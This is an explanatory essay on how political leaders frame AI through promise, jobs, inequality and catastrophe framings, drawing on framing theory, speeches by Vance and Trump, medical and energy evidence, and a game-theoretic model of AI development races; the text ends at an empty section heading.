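# How political leaders frame AI: economic disruption, inequality and catastrophic risk

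## What a political framing of AI consists of

Presidents, ministers and legislators describe artificial intelligence (AI) in competing ways. Some present it as a source of medical cures and economic growth, others as a destroyer of jobs, a way to enrich its owners, or a danger to human survival. These descriptions often start from the same facts but lead to different demands on government, such as building power stations for data centers, paying workers who lose their jobs, taxing AI companies, or forbidding the training of stronger systems. Scholars of politics and communication call this framing, which means presenting a subject so that one problem, one cause, one moral judgment and one remedy stand out.

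In *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, the sociologists Benford and Snow (2000) trace the idea of framing mainly to Erving Goffman, who in 1974 used the word "frames" for the mental schemes by which people recognize and label what happens around them. Political researchers later shifted their focus from these schemes to the texts that appeal to them.

### The four functions

By the early 1990s researchers in many fields were using the word "framing" loosely, and the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993) set out in *Framing* to give it a stable meaning. In his definition, a speaker frames a subject by selecting some parts of it and making them salient, which means easier for an audience to notice, understand and remember. A speaker can make a point salient by placing it early, repeating it or tying it to a familiar symbol.

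According to Entman, a complete frame performs four functions: it defines a problem in terms of what some agent is doing and the harm or benefit that results, identifies the cause, morally judges that cause and its effects, and offers a remedy with a prediction of its results. His example is American news coverage of foreign civil wars during the Cold War. Reports treated certain wars as a problem, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned them as atheistic aggressors and recommended American support for the other side.

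Entman notes that one sentence can perform several of these functions, that many sentences perform none, and that a frame may lack some of them. A minister who says only that AI will transform medicine has made a promise without naming an obstacle or a policy. Listeners could supply the missing parts from memory, but Entman doubts that most people do so on most political subjects, because they know too little and pay too little attention.

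To show how much presentation can matter, he retells an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600. One program would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, so it would also save 200 on average. Of those asked, 72% chose the certain option. Kahneman and Tversky then described the same two programs by the number of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. With this wording, only 22% chose the certain option.

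The experiment behind that 50-point swing held the facts fixed and changed the wording, whereas politicians usually change which facts the audience hears and have opponents who answer them. The swing therefore doesn't measure what a speech can do. Another of Entman's examples is closer to ordinary politics. In American surveys, a majority backed the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, but a majority backed mandatory testing when it stressed public health. Entman adds that a committed civil libertarian might reject testing however the pollster put the question, so finding a frame in a text does not establish that it changed anyone's opinion.

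What a frame omits can matter as much as what it contains. Entman writes that before the 1991 Gulf War, the debate among American leaders and in news reports was over whether to attack Iraq soon or to try sanctions first and probably attack later. The debate left out negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. Few people heard the case for negotiation, so few supported it, and politicians felt no pressure to consider it. A debate about AI could similarly leave out whether to build stronger systems at all, if one side wanted companies to build them quickly and the other wanted the same but with more testing.

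### Diagnosis, remedy and blame

Researchers who study social movements divide framing a little differently. Benford and Snow, restating a scheme they first published in 1988, distinguish diagnosis (what is wrong, and who or what is to blame), prognosis (what to do about it) and motivation (why the listener should join in). "Remedy" is a clearer word than "prognosis", which suggests a forecast. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, used the distinction between diagnosis and remedy to code parliamentary speeches about AI and work.

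The split is useful because people can disagree at any step. Benford and Snow describe the nuclear disarmament movement of the 1980s, whose members all feared nuclear war but fought bitterly over its cause. Different peace groups blamed a general moral decline, runaway technology, the defense industry, capitalism, or one or both superpowers. Politicians who fear losing control of AI can divide in a similar way, with some blaming greedy companies and others blaming rival states. The American movement against the death penalty divided at a later step. Its members shared a goal, but one wing campaigned for abolition while the other tried to save condemned prisoners case by case.

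Benford and Snow report some research suggesting that naming particular problems and causes narrows the range of solutions that seem reasonable, though they describe the matter as still open to empirical study. The evidence they cite comes from social movements. The link may well be looser for governments, which have to reckon with coalition partners, budgets and courts.

In *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989), the political scientist Deborah Stone examined the causal part of a framing, which is how political actors explain where a problem came from. *Developing Causal Stories*, a chapter in an open textbook on public administration, describes the four kinds of cause in her later work. An accidental cause is fate or bad luck, as with a flood. An intentional cause is someone who knowingly did harm, such as a cigarette maker that kept selling after it had evidence of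 the danger. An inadvertent cause is a well-meant action that had bad results. A mechanical cause is a thing without a will of its own that people have "designed, programmed, or trained" to produce certain effects, a description that fits AI closely.

Suppose a firm brings in AI and dismisses 500 clerks. Politicians can explain the same dismissals in different ways, and each explanation suggests a different response. If the cause is technological progress, the dismissals resemble a flood, and the natural response is relief for the victims. A politician who says that the managers chose profit over their staff will look for a penalty or a prohibition. One who blames neglect, such as a ministry's failure to update its training courses, will want to reform the ministry. If the software used a faulty rule to rank the clerks for dismissal, the obvious demands are to inspect the software and to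 decide whether its maker or its user is responsible. Stone called such disputes "fights about the possibility of control and the assignment of responsibility", in a passage from her later book that Warnement (2015) quotes in *Defining, Explaining and Testing the Role of Focusing Events in Policy Change*.

Causal stories do not dictate policy, however. *Measles, Media and Memory*, a study of newspaper coverage, applies Stone's scheme and finds that journalists first treated measles as an accident of nature. They later blamed ignorance and careless budget cuts, and then people who deliberately spread or believed misinformation. Stone had associated stories of inadvertent harm with liberals and stories of intentional harm with conservatives. But as coverage shifted toward intentional harm, American vaccination policy moved in the opposite political direction, with a larger federal role and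 wider powers to require vaccination.

### One test result in four framings

A result from AI research shows how the parts of a political framing fit together. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced a test of how much paid remote work AI can do. The test gives real freelance projects to AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. An agent's score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge its work at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%.

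A political leader can accurately say that the best agent matched a professional on one paid project in forty, or that it fell short on 97.5% of them. Neither statement means that AI could do 2.5% of jobs, because the index counts self-contained projects and most jobs include a good deal of work that nobody could hand over as one. The score also doesn't measure how many clients have replaced freelancers or what has happened to freelancers' pay. It dates from October 2025, and both framings depend heavily on how far later agents improve on it.

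Four framings account for most of what leaders do with facts like this one:

- The **promise framing** presents AI as a source of cures, energy, growth or national strength that government should speed up.
- The **jobs framing** presents it as a threat to employment, wages or the quality of work.
- The **inequality framing** presents it as a shift of wealth and power toward its owners or toward rich countries.
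- The **catastrophe framing** presents it as a possible cause of mass death, the collapse of vital services or a permanent loss of human control.

Political leaders' remedies include enablement, which is policy that speeds the adoption of AI through investment, infrastructure or lighter rules, and compensation, which makes up for workers' losses through income support, redistribution or shorter hours. Others are pre-release testing, in which government or outside examiners study a model before the public can use it, and a moratorium, which is a legal halt to an activity until stated conditions are met.

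| Framing | Problem | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | The country is slow to use a cheap new source of skilled work, and rivals may profit first | Red tape, scarce electricity, timid institutions | Enablement |
| Jobs | Freelancers, and then employees, lose commissions and bargaining power | Clients and employers replace people faster than people can retrain | Training, limits on replacement, compensation |
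| Inequality | Money that once paid many workers goes to a few companies | A handful of firms own the models and the computers that run them | Taxes on AI profits, public ownership, wider access |
| Catastrophe | Systems that work alone for long periods may soon be too capable to control | Developers compete to build faster than they can make systems safe | Pre-release testing, a moratorium, international limits |

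The problem in the promise row is delay, because a leader who wants government to act on good news still needs an obstacle for it to overcome. Leaders who use the promise framing condemn timidity, while those who use the catastrophe framing condemn recklessness, which helps to explain why people who hold one framing tend to hear the other as an insult.

Each framing in the table also relies on claims that go beyond the test result, and it is only as sound as those claims. The promise framing needs evidence that faster adoption would raise output and that the rules in question are what slows adoption. The jobs framing needs evidence that clients are actually replacing people. The inequality framing assumes that the savings go to the owners of AI rather than to customers through lower prices. The catastrophe framing requires the largest inference, from competence at freelance projects to abilities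 or behavior that could endanger large numbers of people. Researchers can investigate all of these claims.

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, divides the subject differently. He studied American debate from 2017 to 2019 using an innovation frame, an ethics frame and a competition frame, the last about losing to China. Supporters of the innovation frame typically asked for research money and a larger AI workforce, while supporters of the ethics frame were more likely to want strict regulation. The promise framing combines innovation with competition, because both are arguments for speed. Schiff's ethics frame covered inequality, bias, transparency and safety, and he notes that a separate "AI safety" frame has since gained ground. Of the 1,477 messages about AI that he collected from members of Congress on Twitter, 417 used the innovation frame,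 413 the ethics frame and 187 the competition frame. At least 460 therefore used none of them, which supports Entman's remark that political language often contains no framing.

### Factual claims, framings and policies

Two party leaders could both accept a forecast that AI agents will match professionals on 80% of the index's projects within a year, and still frame it differently. One might call it the greatest gain in productivity since electricity and propose faster permits for data centers. The other might call it the end of the freelance middle class and propose a fund for displaced workers. Fact-checking the forecast would not settle their dispute, because both already accept it.

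The same policy can fit more than one framing. A moratorium on new data centers might appeal to a legislator who fears for jobs, to another who resents the wealth of technology companies and to a third who thinks AI may escape human control. Chueri and Törnberg observe that some parties see retraining as a way to support the adoption of AI, while others see it as a way to help workers adapt. A vote for a bill is therefore weak evidence of how a legislator sees the problem.

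Stone went further and wrote that causal theories in politics are neither right nor wrong. This is a persuasive description of how politicians use them, since the sides act as if they were searching for the true cause while they compete over which idea will guide policy. But it goes too far as a rule for judging what politicians say. Whether a company dismissed its clerks because of AI or because its sales had collapsed is a factual question with an answer, although payroll data can't settle the moral question of whether the company had a duty to keep them.

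Entman allows that speakers frame issues both consciously and unconsciously, guided by beliefs they may never examine, so framing is not always manipulation. Schiff stresses its strategic use to widen or narrow the group of people who seem entitled to a say. A technical matter seems to belong to engineers and officials, but everyone has a stake in AI once it is framed as a question of who gets the money. Schiff cites the political scientist Theodore Lowi's observation that redefining an issue in redistributive terms can broaden the base of support or opposition. A leader can also sincerely believe a framing and choose it because it polls well. The text of a speech rarely shows which motive prevailed. The speaker's conduct is better evidence, such as whether they repeat the message to an audience that dislikes it or vote for it when doing so hurts them politically.

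### Prepared texts and improvised remarks

A political statement is one that office-holders, candidates or governments make on the record in that role. Speeches and remarks on the floor of a legislature are the obvious examples. Bills often open with "findings", the facts sponsors use to justify the law, and these can be unusually explicit about causes. Governments also issue joint declarations with other governments, and fact sheets that explain a decision to the press. Company executives frame AI too, and often greatly influence politicians, but they do not answer to voters for what they say.

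Prepared speeches and joint declarations support different conclusions. Staff draft a speech, advisers and lawyers revise it, and the result shows what an office is willing to defend. Its omissions are also somewhat informative, since several people could have added what was missing. Even more people revise a joint declaration, and each government can resist phrases it dislikes. The final text is good evidence of the minimum that all the signatories could accept, but it doesn't reliably show what any one of them thinks, particularly about blame.

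An improvised remark may reveal what comes to a leader's mind without a script, but it may equally be a slip or a joke. The reporter has often supplied half the framing. A president who answers "yes, very worried" when asked about AI destroying jobs has accepted the reporter's choice of problem (job losses) and cause (AI), and has added only a judgment. The president's silence about remedies means little, because nobody asked about them. The same worry volunteered in a dozen unscripted settings over several months would be much stronger evidence. Where a transcript departs from the text that an office released in advance, the added lines also count as improvised, even in a formal speech.

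## The promise of cures, cheap energy and national advantage

On February 11, 2025, U.S. Vice President J. D. Vance addressed the AI Action Summit in Paris, a meeting of governments and technology companies. Britain had named the first summit in the series, in 2023, the AI Safety Summit. Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" instead, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He expected "countless revolutionary applications" in areas such as national security and health care. He warned that restricting the technology now would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations".

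Those few sentences contain most of the promise framing, which holds that AI will bring very large benefits and that regulation does harm by delaying them. Nobody can point to the victims of this harm. Politicians who warn of job losses can visit a closed office, but those who warn of delay have to talk about cures and companies that would have existed under other rules.

A simple calculation makes the argument persuasive. If a technology will save 10,000 lives a year once hospitals have it, a rule that delays it by a year results in 10,000 avoidable deaths, however prudent the rule looks. But the calculation is correct only if the technology saves that many people, the rule is what delays it, and the rule itself saves nobody. Much of the dispute over the promise framing is about whether those conditions hold.

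### Regulation as the obstacle

Vance said in Paris that the Trump administration would keep American AI "the gold standard" worldwide, oppose excessive regulation, keep AI free of ideological bias and make sure that its growth favored workers. He added that AI would make people more productive and would never replace them. A leader who wants faster adoption has to offer some such reassurance, since people who expect to lose their jobs are unlikely to support it.

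Vance warned that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". *The U.S. Will Continue To Be the 'Gold Standard' in AI*, an editorial from the American government's broadcaster, VOA, quotes him making a stronger claim, that a new industrial revolution "will never come to pass if overregulation deters innovators" from taking risks. "Never" is hard to defend. Strict European rules might slow European firms or send their investors to America, but Vance had just promised that the United States, which he called the leader in AI, would not adopt such rules, so the revolution would presumably still happen there. Heavily regulated countries would more plausibly get the benefits later and earn less from them.

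As evidence, Vance cited two European Union laws, the Digital Services Act, which sets duties for online platforms, and the GDPR, which governs the use of personal data. He said small firms faced endless compliance costs under the GDPR or risked massive fines, and that some had blocked European users. Neither law is specifically about AI, but research gives his argument some support. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, found that websites cut their use of outside technology vendors by 15% just after the GDPR took effect, while the market for those vendors became 17% more concentrated. That fits Vance's claim that restrictions help "incumbents", the companies already on top. It doesn't show whether the gain in privacy justified these effects, a question Vance did not discuss.

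"The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," US Vice President JD Vance said (The Washington Times, 2025). He argued that countries would win it by building power plants and chip factories. Despite this contrast, safety and construction mostly don't compete for the same effort, because the people who test AI models are not the people who build the plants and factories. The two conflict only in particular cases, such as when a test delays a release.

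Vance also accused "hostile foreign adversaries" of using AI to rewrite history, spy on users and censor speech, according to Grabien's partial transcript, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*. He said some authoritarian governments had stolen AI to strengthen their armed forces, and that his administration would stop them. More than 60 nations signed a joint statement at the summit, but the United States did not, the Associated Press (2025) reported.

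### Trump's address to the United Nations

President Donald Trump made a similar case to the United Nations General Assembly on September 22, 2026. According to Roll Call's transcript, he opened with American growth, American energy and his effort to remove "every single unnecessary regulation". He turned to AI about half an hour later, in a passage quoted at length by the technology news site Slashdot in *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI, Wants It Renamed 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). He rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, said AI would be "bigger than the Industrial Revolution", and claimed that the United States had a large lead over China.

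Trump tried to discredit people who warn about AI by saying that the same people had predicted global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, checked this claim for the Associated Press. The 12-year figure came from a 2018 UN report, which estimated how long the world had before warming passed 1.5 degrees Celsius and did not predict that everyone would die. Trump also said that the planet had been cooling, but it had warmed by about 0.45 degrees in the previous 12 years.

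The comparison would be weak even if the history were right, because a forecaster's bad record is a reason to trust the next forecast less but is not evidence about AI. The two groups are also different. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, points out that the heads of two leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, were due to brief the UN Security Council on AI the next day. Ten days before Trump spoke, Amodei had published an essay calling for the whole industry to develop its models more slowly.

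Stan (2026), in *Trump tells the UN that AI is now ‘super intelligence’*, noted that news outlets had transcribed Trump's remarks differently and could not find an official transcript that day. Most of the differences are trivial. For example, the Associated Press has "here and after" where Slashdot has "hereinafter". Innocent (2026), in *Whoever wins AI race will dominate the world*, quotes Trump as saying "whoever wins Superintelligence wins", while Slashdot has "super intelligent" and marks it as a slip.

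*Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026) quotes Trump as saying that AI is "actually amazing, but we have to be careful", which sounds like a warning about the technology. Slashdot's text has a full stop after "amazing", and after "careful" Trump goes on to say that "it is exactly the opposite of what it purports". He was explaining why he disliked the word "artificial" at that point, so he may have been telling people to be careful with the word.

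A later passage is better evidence of how much caution Trump expressed. He promised to be "very careful" and said that the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies would "rein things in" if they had to. Moments later he said that the government would encourage the technology, "not rein it in". The two statements are consistent if Trump thinks of AI's harms as crimes. In Stone's terms for causal stories, he was describing an intentional cause, a culprit whom prosecutors can pursue after the event. Prosecution is a poor answer to an accident, and it comes too late if the damage is very large. Pre-release testing addresses both cases, but it causes delay, which is the harm in the promise framing.

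Henry Hoffmann, chair of the computer science department at the University of Chicago, told Borenstein that Trump and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had both oversimplified. Guterres had spoken of "killer robots". Hoffmann said one had made AI a science-fiction movie and the other had made it "a nonissue".

Other leaders at the UN praised AI but, unlike Vance and Trump, did not treat rules as the obstacle to its benefits. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted "a single set of global principles and standards" that would unlock AI's potential while limiting its risks. Similar reasoning is common in trade, where companies often prefer one common standard to dozens of national ones. President Alexander Stubb of Finland called AI the most consequential technology in human history and wanted governments to cooperate in controlling it.

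### "Super Intelligence"

In the same speech, Trump announced that American government documents would replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". He said the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Kovac reports that days earlier Trump had asked his social media followers to choose between "superior", "extreme" and "supreme" intelligence.

On September 29, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) is headlined "President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence". According to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), the order covers official letters, websites, reports and policy documents, and under it the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms. It sets no deadline for agencies to switch and does not require them to change documents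 they have already issued. The order defines Super Intelligence using the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, and Dickey's *AI by any other name?* notes that the legal definitions stay the same for now. Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026) reports that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition, which Congress would have to pass.

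The change is still a clear case of framing, because the new name includes a favorable judgment. An official writing about fraud committed with Super Intelligence has to call the tool by a flattering name. Researchers and AI companies also already used the word "superintelligence", generally to mean a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. People who think governments should allow ordinary AI but forbid superintelligence now have trouble stating their position in official American vocabulary, which uses the same term for both.

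The name may not stay flattering, though, because "super" suggests power, which can frighten people. Trump himself said on December 4 that "sometimes it might be too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the remark and reports that some agencies were still writing "AI" more than two months after the order. The world leaders who spoke after Trump at the UN had also kept using the old term.

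On the day he signed the order, Trump spoke to reporters after a lunch with technology executives. In Roll Call's transcript, *Press Gaggle* (2026), a reporter first asks who should be accountable when an AI agent commits a crime such as hacking. Trump answered, "It's not AI, it's SI," and explained the new name. When another reporter asked what a "bad actor" could do with the technology, he replied that "a good actor can do tremendous in terms of medical". Both questions were about dangers, and he responded with a new name and a benefit. These unscripted answers suggest that the promise framing comes easily to him, though a few exchanges on a day of celebration are weak evidence of what he believes.

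### Better detection and actual cures

Trump told the reporters that people were already "finding solutions to problems that they never thought even possible", but in that answer he named no disease, drug or trial. Medical promises are often this vague, which makes them hard to refute or act on. It helps to ask whether AI has improved diagnosis, improved treatment or produced a cure.

There is good evidence that AI can help find illness. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports the full results of a Swedish randomized trial of breast cancer screening in about 106,000 women. In the ordinary group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Two radiologists then read each of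 the mammograms with the highest scores, and one read each of the others.

Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at the screening appointment, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Earlier results from the same trial showed that AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, a large reduction for hospitals that are short of radiologists.

Detection is valuable only if it changes what happens to the patient. One sign that it does would be a fall in interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, often because a woman has felt a lump. The trial found 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, but this 12% reduction was not statistically significant, so chance could easily account for it. Some of the additional cancers found at screening might also have grown too slowly ever to cause trouble, and treating those would do harm. To learn whether AI-supported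 screening saves lives, researchers would have to follow the women for many more years and count deaths.

The radiologists' patients still need the same surgery and drugs, so none of this is a cure. Evidence about treatment comes from other trials. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) reports a trial of a drug that a company developed with AI to treat a disease that scars the lungs. The trial gave 71 patients either the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. By the end, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 milliliters more air than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 milliliters less. This is much closer to what people imagine when a president talks about medical solutions. But the trial was small and short, its main purpose was to check safety, and it did not show that the drug cures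 the disease.

Both trials also show why medical advances take time. AI can shorten the search for a promising molecule, but patients still have to take the drug for months or years before anyone knows whether it works. Lighter rules for AI companies would not change how fast lungs heal or tumors grow. The Swedish hospitals could have adopted AI without a trial, and some women might have benefited sooner, but nobody would have known that the software caught more cancers without raising more false alarms. When regulation does slow medicine down, the cause is usually the rules on drug approval, medical devices and patient data, which governments could reform without changing the rules for AI developers.

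### Energy and the electricity bill

Leaders claim that AI will make energy cheaper and, separately, that countries must produce more energy to have AI. Vance made the second claim in Paris, where he said the industry was "hungry for reliable power" and criticized allied countries for driving such power off their grids. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, also competed on energy supply by offering his country's nuclear electricity. He joked that France would not "drill, baby, drill" but "plug, baby, plug", according to Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025).

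The claim that AI can make energy cheaper has some basis. An overhead power line sags as it heats up, so grid operators limit how much electricity it may carry, and they usually set the limit for a hot, still day. With sensors on the line and software that predicts wind and temperature, they can safely send more through it in cooler or windier weather. The International Energy Agency (2025), in *Energy and AI*, estimated that such methods could free up to 175 gigawatts of transmission capacity on existing lines worldwide. That would reduce the need for new lines, which are slow and expensive to build. Whether households save money depends on how regulators set prices, and so far most households have heard more about data centers' electricity use than about these possible savings.

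The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi et al., 2024) estimated that data centers used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023 and would use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. The effect on electricity prices varies considerably by region. The operator of PJM, a grid that serves 13 states and the District of Columbia, holds auctions to set what it pays power stations to be available when demand peaks. If expected demand grows faster than supply, the auction price rises for every station, old or new, and customers of all kinds pay it. The grid's independent monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimated in January 2026 that existing and planned data centers accounted for about $23 billion, or nearly half, of the total cost of three successive auctions.

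Elsewhere, growing demand has held prices down. *Factors Influencing Recent Trends in Retail Electricity Prices in the United States* (Wiser et al., 2025) compared states between 2019 and 2024 and found that prices tended to rise less where electricity use grew more. A utility has to pay for its poles and wires however much electricity it sells, and a large new customer shares that cost. The two findings are compatible because new demand lowers bills while the grid has spare capacity and raises them once the grid runs short. Data center construction has been pushing more regions toward a shortage. A national average therefore does little to explain why a bill went up in Virginia or Ohio.

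The Trump administration's answer is the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which the White House website lists among its key initiatives. Technology companies that sign it promise to pay for the power supply and grid connections that their data centers need. The pledge deals well with the risk that a utility may build a line for a single data center and charge everybody for it. It is less effective in the auctions, where a company that pays its own bill in full can still raise its neighbors' prices unless it also brings new power stations into service by the time its data center opens. The pledge is also voluntary, so a household that thinks it is paying for a data center cannot rely on the pledge alone to get its money back.

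A pledge about bills also doesn't settle complaints about water, noise and land. Shehabi and colleagues estimate that American data centers directly consumed about 17 billion gallons of water in 2023. That is less than half a day of the country's public water supply, but a single large site can strain a small town's water supply in a dry region. People everywhere can benefit from using AI, while those who live beside a data center bear the effects on local water, noise and land. They may also get tax revenue and some jobs, mostly during construction.

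Gallup found that about 70% of Americans oppose an AI data center in their own area. In November 2026, voters passed 46 of the 47 ballot measures restricting data centers. These votes are stronger evidence than the poll because they have consequences, but they were not a national referendum, and campaigners put such measures on the ballot where they expect to win. Some voters may have wanted cheaper electricity and others less AI. In Congress, supporters of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act want to halt construction nationwide.

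People who accept the promise framing can see these results as the problem it predicts, local resistance to something of national value. In mid-September Trump went further and claimed that there was a conspiracy against AI data centers. A simpler explanation is that people near a proposed site have compared what they would gain with what they would lose. A leader would be more likely to change their minds by lowering their electricity bills than by giving a speech about China.

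### How much growth so far

Vance told the Paris summit that the world would spend around $700 billion on AI in 2028 and that over half of it would probably go to the United States. Leaders often present such investment as already a benefit, but it is money spent in the hope of a return, and where it goes also matters.

The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centers had so far raised American GDP by about 0.3%. The gain is small for what is on course to be among the largest peacetime investment booms in the country's history, because GDP counts what a country produces and most of the money goes to imports. If an American company spends $100 million on servers from Taiwan, investment and imports each rise by $100 million, and the two cancel out in GDP. Furman put the gain at about 0.6% once he included the stock market boom, which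 makes shareholders richer and more willing to spend.

Furman called the signs of higher productivity from AI "debatable and not large". Productivity matters more than the construction figures, because a country can't become much richer by building data centers unless the work done in them makes other businesses more productive. His estimates therefore don't support the claim that AI is already transforming the economy.

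Furman's figures don't refute Trump's comparison with the Industrial Revolution either. Economic historians estimate that British output per person grew by well under 1% a year during its first decades, and a critic in 1790 could have called its effects debatable and not large. AI may also spread faster than steam power did. Furman's figures cover only the past, so they can't rule out the promised gains. To argue honestly for those gains, leaders would need to say which figures should rise and by when.

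### Why "whoever wins" makes restraint look like surrender

At the UN, Trump said that whoever wins super intelligence is "the group that wins", but he didn't say what winning consists of. His wording treats AI as a single prize that one side takes whole, whereas in most industries a country can come second and still do well. Germany, for example, stayed rich even as American companies came to dominate software. If AI is a single prize, every month of caution helps the rival, and an agreement to go slower looks like a trick to make the leader stop.

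Some of this is reasonable. If one country had AI that could disable another's defenses or design far better weapons, even a short lead could matter a great deal. Vance's complaint about surveillance and censorship points to a real difference in how governments may use AI. Someone who thinks China would keep developing AI even if America paused can consistently oppose an American pause and still wish both countries would slow down.

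But a race to build AI can create the danger its participants hope to avoid. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) shows this with a simple model. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Safety takes time, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Every team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

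Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader has an advantage of *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by reducing its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. Winning this way is worth about *s* − *d* to the follower, while losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is therefore worthwhile whenever *s* is greater than *d*/*e*, so the most safety the leader can choose without giving the follower a reason to overtake is *d*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

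Suppose the leading team is ahead by 0.2. If each team regards the other's victory as a disaster (an enmity, *e*, of 1), the leading team can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of catastrophe. If enmity falls to 0.4, the safety level can rise to 0.5, and if enmity falls to 0.2, the team can be completely safe. Only the teams' opinion of each other differs between these cases. Talk of "whoever wins" concerns that opinion, and political leaders who tell their citizens that second place means ruin are raising *e*.

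In the model, a bigger lead allows more safety, so Trump's claim that the United States leads China "by a lot", if true, is an argument for using part of that lead for testing. Leaders who say that their country is far ahead and also that it must not slow down need to explain how the two claims fit together. The model also partly supports Vance and Trump, because a leading country that gives up its advantage makes the race closer and therefore more dangerous. It supports keeping a lead and using it, as well as agreements in which both sides slow down and the distance between them stays the same.

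The model simplifies real competition. It has one winner and one finishing line, and it assumes that making a product safer always slows development. In practice, a company whose product keeps failing may lose customers to a more careful one. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) argues, without relying on a model, that talk of a race is risky even when no race exists, because it can start one and make it harder for the supposed rivals to discuss safety.

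The United States and China could at least have discussed mutual restraint in September 2026. Before the General Assembly, leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures for advanced AI. Neither the United States nor China signed, according to AFP's *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). Trump was due to meet Chinese president Xi Jinping that week, and Roytburg expected them to discuss AI. Trump called international control a "globalist scheme", as if an agreement would bind only the United States, when it would also bind China.

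### The remedies that follow

If delay is the harm, the obvious remedy is to remove its causes, such as slow permitting. In July 2025 Trump signed an order to speed up federal approval of data centers and the power equipment they need. A quicker federal permit makes sense where paperwork is holding up a project, but it helps much less where transformers are in short supply or a town doesn't want the building, and it may anger the town.

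Public investment suits leaders who think timid investors or weak infrastructure are holding AI back. At the Paris summit the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a plan to raise €200 billion in public and private money for AI. She and Vance promised similar benefits from AI but disagreed about what stood in the way. Governments can also attach conditions to public money, such as access for universities or a share of the profits, which allows people who worry about inequality to support it.

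The argument for federal override of state laws follows from the complaint about red tape. Complying with 50 different sets of rules is expensive, and small companies can afford it less easily than large ones. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But unless Congress writes a national standard, removing state rules leaves no standard, and voters who passed a local restriction may conclude that their representatives in Washington have overruled them to benefit an industry they don't trust.

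Voluntary commitments let a government respond to fear without causing delay. Examples include the Ratepayer Protection Pledge and the White House Accord of September 29, 2026, which covers safety. Companies can agree to such promises quickly and revise them as the technology changes, while a statute may be out of date by the time it passes. The consequences of breaking a promise are less clear. When a reporter asked Trump whether the accord was binding in any way, he answered, "I think it's morally binding, yeah."

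## Job loss as the problem

In Paris, Vance promised that AI would never replace workers. Politicians who frame AI as a jobs problem doubt this, but they disagree about what will go wrong. Some expect AI to replace large numbers of workers faster than they can find other work. Others expect a transition that will be hard on many workers but will end, as earlier ones did. Still others worry less about the number of jobs than about what jobs will be like once software assigns shifts, measures the pace of work and recommends whom to fire.

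These predictions call for different policies. If work disappears permanently, new skills won't help much, and governments have to restrict the replacement of workers or support people who have no jobs. If the losses are temporary, training and benefits between jobs make more sense, because restrictions would hold back the growth that creates new jobs. Neither approach does much for a warehouse worker who keeps her job but is timed by software between parcels. She needs rights at work, such as limits on monitoring or a manager who can overrule the software.

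Politicians who fear the same losses can also explain them differently. In Fox Business' *Lawmakers debate AI’s impact on white-collar jobs as disruption fears grow*, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, imagines millions of people coming back from lunch to find their jobs gone. She compares the danger to bad weather, an accidental cause in Stone's terms, and wants the country to prepare for it. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, names an intentional cause: corporations that he says are waging a "war against workers". He wants to take power away from them.

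### How Senate staff arrived at 97 million jobs

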